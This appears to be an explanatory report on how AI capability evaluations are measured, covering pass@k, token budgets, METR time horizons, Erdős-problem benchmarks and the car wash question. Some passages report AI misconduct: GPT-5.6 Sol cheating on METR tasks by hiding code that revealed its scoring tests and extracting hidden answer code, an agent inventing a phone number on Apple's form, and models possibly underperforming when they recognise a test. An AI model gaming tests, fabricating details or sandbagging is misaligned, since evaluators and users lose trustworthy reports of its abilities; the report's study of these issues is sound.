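Running a system several times and keeping the best result needs no new tools or training. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, measures how much this helps. The obvious way to calculate it, treating the observed success rate as the true one, gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is 20%, which makes its pass@5 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Ten runs will sometimes show a rate of 10% and sometimes 30%, and the calculation then gives 41% or 83%. The low result is 26 points below the true 67% and the high one only 16 points above it, so the errors don't cancel out.

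The estimator introduced earlier, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for c successes in n runs, avoids this bias by calculating the share of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success. In the example, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The estimator is right on average because every group of k runs is a fair sample of k independent runs. It needs at least k runs, all with the same model, harness and budget.

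Testers don't always meet that last condition. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes one of the organisation's older tests, in which GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice. It solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so Epoch AI reported a pass@2 of 17%, compared with 13% for each run. One run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch AI's harness, so some of the difference may come from the change of harness rather than from chance.

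A user can achieve the pass@k rate in practice only if a person or a program can recognise the correct attempt, as the automatic tests did for the programmer. If a user makes five attempts in the example above and has to pick one at random, her chance of a correct answer is still 20%, not 78%. With an imperfect check, her chance will usually fall between those two figures.

Mathematics has an unusually good way to check a model's answers. If a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program can check whether it is valid. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in a report on ten results from OpenAI that this removes the need to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Few other fields have a comparable check; a doctor who receives five different diagnoses, for example,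 can't run a program to find the right one.

### How much larger budgets help

A system can also spend more computation on a single attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested how far this raises scores (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Adding earlier AISI results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

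All six models used the same simple harness, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier part. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended if three in a row were essentially the same. The researchers ran every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned.

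The table compares this study's budget with the largest budget that published tests typically allow. The gains are averages over the models and both conditions.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
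| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Computation matters for software too, but the gains on the two software benchmarks are small because published tests already allow a lot of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rises by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that improvement evidently comes before the usual limit. The FrontierMath gain, reported as 11.7 ± 11.0, is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

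On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, even though that budget is tiny. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right, but only 8.3 points when they did not.

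These scores share a weakness with pass@k, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, the scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

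A tester with a fixed token budget can spend it all on one long run or divide it among several short ones. Researchers compared one run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The ten short runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. A tenth of the budget may not be enough to finish a difficult problem, whereas extra runs with the full budget each could only add chances to succeed.

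Newer models made better use of large budgets. They solved more tasks at least twice in five runs, a threshold that excludes single lucky successes. Except on HealthBench, they also succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve. This looks better than the slow improvement in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues reported, but the two results aren't directly comparable because McFadyen and colleagues' measure rises with every extra success and outcome consistency doesn't always.

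### Long tasks and tight budgets

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A test capped below 10 million would have recorded all of these as failures. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with the security company Irregular, in which each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

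Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks several times. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is so small that almost no runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a business, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a determined attacker could achieve may need a larger one.

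Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise faster than the power law predicts. Even at an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task would need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which would be millions or tens of millions, not billions. AISI had not yet published the full analysis, so the direction of the relationship is better supported than the exact figures.

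A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its cybersecurity exercises would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14, and makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

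McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do. A model that stops improving in their harness may have reached its limit, or it may need a different harness.

### What "82%" means in *The Capability Frontier*

Different models fail on different questions, so choosing well among several models for each question can beat using the best single one. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the largest gain this could bring. They gave 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. They then compared the best single model on each benchmark with a selector that never chooses wrongly.

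| Method | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Ideal choice of one model before it answers | 88.8% | 54% |
| Ideal choice among one answer from each model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ideal choice among ten answers from each model | 95.2% | 82% |

The paper's subtitle states that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is the reduction in the error rate, averaged over the benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by about 13 points. (The best single models' average accuracy is also 82%, by coincidence.) Averaging the reductions gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that were nearly solved already. On one set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench, it rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, which counts as only 56%. The average error rate itself fell from 17.6%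 to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%.

To achieve this, the selector has up to 210 answers to each question and a judge that always recognises a correct one at no cost. Fowler and colleagues state both assumptions but still describe the gains as achievable today. That is plausible for programs with thorough tests, but to judge a medical calculation perfectly, the judge would already need to have the answer. Luck also matters on questions with few possible answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the ideal choice among one answer from each of the 21 models scored 100%. But 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of the models' ability.

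Reaching 82% also raises the average cost per question from $0.17 to $9.34, about 55 times as much. The researchers expect that asking the models one at a time and stopping at the first correct answer, or a similar method, would cost much less. Reaching 54% doesn't require judging finished answers, but it does require knowing in advance which model is most likely to get each question right.

The paper is more careful than earlier work about overestimating how much researchers would gain by choosing the best model for each question. This overestimate arises because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If a researcher runs each model ten times and picks the one with the most correct answers, its score will be about 79% on average, although no model is better than 50%.

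To correct for this, Fowler and colleagues measured how the estimate falls with more runs per model, fitted a curve, and extended it to an unlimited number of runs. They checked the result against a separate statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's strengths. The correction changed accuracy by only 1.2% on average, but without it the estimated costs would have been off by 37.5%. Accuracy may have changed so little because there is no bias on questions that a model always or never gets right. They acknowledge that ten runs are few for this method. The simplest form of their curve fits well only from about 50 runs.

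### Open-world evaluations

All of these studies use tasks that a program can score. Some of the most valuable work, such as getting a product approved and onto the market, takes days or weeks and has no program to score it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for testing agents on such work directly. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live services. Researchers read the record of its work closely instead of reducing it to a score. They may also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a website's check that the visitor is human.

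In their own first test, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were mainly interested in the paperwork, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms, rather than the programming. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own virtual computer and accounts. The researchers told the agent they were testing it. A model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, but a success shows the capability whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

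The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything to Apple, which approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

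People stepped in five times. Four of these were because of Apple's rules or a crash of the harness, and the fifth was because the agent could not find login details it had already received. The researchers attributed the crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. The record also shows that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. Reporting only that the agent succeeded would have hidden this. The researchers suspect that their instructions, which said they would judge the agent on how much avoidable help it needed, may have encouraged it to invent the number.

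The run shows that an agent could publish an app with very little help, but not how often an agent would succeed. By the method used for repeated runs, a single success shows, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection. One run also can't establish that one agent is better than another, because the same agent might do better or worse the next time. Other researchers can check the published record, but they can't repeat the test exactly because the internet and Apple's rules keep changing.

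People can also disagree about what a success means. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out how far the compiler fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both could be right, because it was impressive compared with the work of earlier agents but poor compared with professional software. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating before the test what a success would demonstrate.

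### How to check a claimed best result

When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, it rarely says how many problems the model tried. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists this among five weaknesses of such announcements, four of them from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance. It can be unclear how much of the solution had already been published, and nobody has systematically tried the same problems with other models.

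To avoid these weaknesses, Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

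**Contamination.** A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem, although it may still combine known methods. Once the problem is solved, later models may learn the solution in training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI can remove the solved problems and compare models on the rest. For benchmarks with known answers, a reader can ask who has seen those answers. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems in the GPT-5 Pro test. If a model did much better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back, that would be a warning sign of contamination.

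**Selection among many attempts.** Epoch AI also ran Astra on the 68 Erdős problems more times, with larger budgets and different versions of the harness, and reports that Astra solved five across all attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
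| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two problems in the official run, 74 and 126, and it solved both every time. Each solution to the other three cost more than $300, which is over the benchmark's limit. The larger total therefore reflects bigger budgets as well as more attempts, and it is not a proper pass@k because the conditions varied. Epoch AI says the official score is still 3%.

Publishing only a system's successes and their costs can be misleading. Each of Astra's five proofs cost at most $1,384, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, because Astra made another 172 attempts at other problems and solved none of them. These failures don't prove that the other problems are beyond Astra. Most of those problems had two to five attempts, and even five failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as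 45%.

Because the check is so strict, the 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

**Undisclosed human help.** A skilled mathematician can steer a model towards a solution by choosing the problem, giving hints and correcting mistakes. The best check is to repeat the result without that person. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price first obtained a solution to an open problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then ran several models on the problem in its own harness, and three of them, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, solved it at least some of the time, so the solution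 did not depend on Barreto and Price's guidance. If nobody can repeat a result, the published record should at least show when people stepped in and why, as it does for the iPhone app.

**Dependence on the harness.** On the private ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another called the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These features are similar to the two settings that OpenAI had changed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

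The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% score is the better measure of the frontier, because the adapter uses general features that OpenAI designed for the model and does not help with any particular game. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and each headline score is the best of the six. The effort level hardly matters with the adapter, where scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it matters a great deal in the standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

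OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol earned that score in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The technology news site TNW points out this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made it too.

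## How task length changes with the success rate demanded

A programming agent may be almost certain to correct a typo but have only an even chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled programmer all day. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the work. METR usually reports the horizon at a 50% success rate. A user who needs the agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time has to give it much shorter tasks, but it is unclear from METR's data how much shorter.

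### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has tried the task, or nobody has succeeded, METR uses an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite.

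METR then runs each model on every task, typically six to eight times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate plotted against the logarithm of human time is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 100% towards zero. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The fitting program finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the task length at any success rate p as h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β), which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) at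 80%.

### From 50% to 99%

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with a suite of 170 tasks. On that original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven.

A simpler theory predicts a much smaller drop. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Statisticians who work on survival analysis, the study of when things fail, call this a constant hazard. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in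 radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), because the chance of getting through three stretches in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Ord found this ratio close to the measured figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR measured.

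The gap widens at higher success rates. The table extends each curve to 99% and adds figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's newer suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took those figures from METR's data in October 2026.

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, set to the original 50% figure | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 4 min |
| Logistic, through both original figures | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds |
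| Logistic, through both newer figures | 4.9 h | 49 min | 46 seconds |

The entries in the last column are illustrations, not measurements. The same model could be 99% reliable on four-minute tasks or on seven-second tasks, depending on the curve used. A constant hazard would put this model's 80% horizon at about 95 minutes. The 80% figure doesn't rule that out, because its 95% confidence interval on the newer suite runs from 21 to 105 minutes.

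METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, just as errors in an answer key can hide how reliable a system is.

Failures on easy tasks already distort the curve at lower success rates. In a research note from March, METR (2026) changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve has to approach 100% success on very short tasks, so fitting it to even a few failures there flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a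 longer one. When METR fitted other reasonable curves to recent models' results, the 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

Difficulty for AI systems also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a horizon between 2 and 30 minutes can shift a lot when a model's success rate changes only slightly.

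### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord later dropped the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepts an analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter for whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on, and the risk appeared to fall for every model. The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve but gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

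The apparent fall in risk may come from differences between tasks. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and that the risk never changes within a task. It would succeed on about 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Success drops by more than half over the first hour of task length but only slightly over the second, because the agent fails nearly all the tasks with the short half-life at either length. The risk therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task.

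*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve cannot distinguish these explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, tasks on which the risk falls, stays constant or rises could all produce the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, four successes out of four on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task with the same risk per minute. The length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time should then be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the risk rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones.

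Zhao's analysis supports this for the five strongest models in METR's original data, but less clearly in the newer data. When he kept only the newer suite's tasks that people had been timed on, he no longer found the result for any of the ten strongest models. His method also assumes that long tasks are no riskier per minute than short ones, which can't be confirmed from the data. Even if the result holds, it could just mean that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

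### Models that outgrow the tasks

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. If a model solves nearly every task, the data don't show how long tasks must be before it fails.

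Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that point. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

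The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated the length of many of the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Its rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

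Changing the suite also changes the results. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, although the models were the same. METR later corrected an error in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A comparison between two models is therefore sound only if both figures come from the same suite and the same version of the analysis.

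METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but they also make success harder to define.

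### How the scoring of cheating changes a horizon

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

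| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as success | over 270 h | |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for a user, who wants working software, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly, which nobody observed. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the interval became almost meaningless.

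METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company that made the model. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### What a 50% horizon is good for

A 50% horizon is almost useless for judging which tasks an airline could safely leave to an agent. Ord makes the same objection and notes that useful work may require a success rate of 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%.

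METR uses 50% mainly because the horizon is easiest to estimate there. On the curve through the two original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the required success rate from 50% to 49% lengthens the horizon by 7%, while going from 80% to 79% lengthens it by 11% and going from 99% to 98% more than triples it. An error of one percentage point in the measured success rate therefore has little effect on the 50% horizon but makes a 99% horizon useless.

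Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons had both doubled about every seven months since 2019, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days respectively. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them. Individual models can depart from this pattern. On the newer suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon about 2.4 times as long as that of Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon only 1.4 times as long. The intervals are too wide to tell whether reliability improved more slowly.

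Nguyen and Fithian's work gives some support to using horizons to track progress. They estimated each model's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's estimates. The order of the models and the general trend therefore seem more trustworthy than the number of hours given for any one model.

Even if horizons grew at a steady rate, the wait for dependable performance would depend on how success falls as tasks get longer. If horizons double every four months, the more recent rate that Newsroom America gives, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach the present 50% horizon under a constant hazard. It would take almost four years on the logistic curve through the original figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Progress on a benchmark may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues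 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

### Why a horizon is not unattended working time

In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are the time a person would need for the task, which is a measure of its difficulty. They are not how long a model can work on its own. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon without doing anything difficult. The agent that published an iPhone app spent most of ten days checking whether Apple had approved it.

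METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at once. Its long tasks are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex program when each fix reveals another problem.

METR's tasks contain all the information needed to do them, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee, who relies on years of knowledge about a company and its software, might finish the same task in twenty minutes. An agent that can do the task may still be unable to do two hours of that employee's usual work.

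A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined the chance of success. A company with a two-hour task would therefore learn more from running the agent on that task several times than from the agent's horizon.

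## What a widely shared failure shows: the car wash question

Karpathy's example of a model that told him to walk to a car wash echoes a question that spread across social media in February 2026. A Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) counted 943 comments about the post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while defenders complained that the question was unclear.

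### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Four days after Kévin's post, the start-up Opper published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Opper asked each model the question once and then ten more times. The models received no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give their reasoning.

In the single run, 11 of the 53 models answered correctly. The table shows the ten repeated runs.

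| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Of the 530 repeated runs, 106 (20%) were correct, almost the same share as in the single run. But six of the 11 models that had passed the single run failed at least once in the next ten. Perplexity's Sonar failed all ten. Its earlier correct answer had rested on the argument that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. GLM-4.7, which had failed the single run, got six of its ten repeated runs right.

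Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that failed all ten repeated runs. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and one of the 33, Sonar, had already given the correct answer once.

Opper sells companies access to AI models and tools for supplying those models with context, and the post recommends such tools as a remedy. The company published the data from every run, so others can check its counts, but the test conditions also affect the results. A forced choice prevents a model from responding with a clarifying question or covering both possibilities. Opper also left every model on its default settings, which can limit how much a model reasons before answering. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly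 fit this. Grok-4-1 got eight out of ten with reasoning and none without it, but Sonar Reasoning Pro also got none, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's small models, got all ten.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models had a higher success rate, and 46 had a lower one, including GPT-5 at 70%. GPT-5's percentage reflects different answers from one model to the same question, but each person answered only once, so the poll doesn't show how consistent people are. It could be that 71.5% would always say "drive" and the rest would always say "walk", or everyone could be as inconsistent as GPT-5.

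Some of them may also have answered without reading the question properly. Wunderlich describes them as having two buttons and no time to think. The result could arise if 57% pressed a button at random and everyone else read the question and chose "drive". Few readers would conclude that more than a quarter of people don't know that a car has to be at the car wash. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies to people as well as models.

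### What a different prompt can do

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that failed all ten of Opper's repeated runs. Jo tested whether other instructions would help by asking Sonnet 4.5 the question with six different system prompts, 20 times each, at a distance of 100 metres. InterviewMate, an interview-coaching service, had answered "drive" where standalone models said "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of the service's prompt was responsible.

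| Instructions before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 30% |
| Adviser, using the STAR method | 85% |
| Adviser, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

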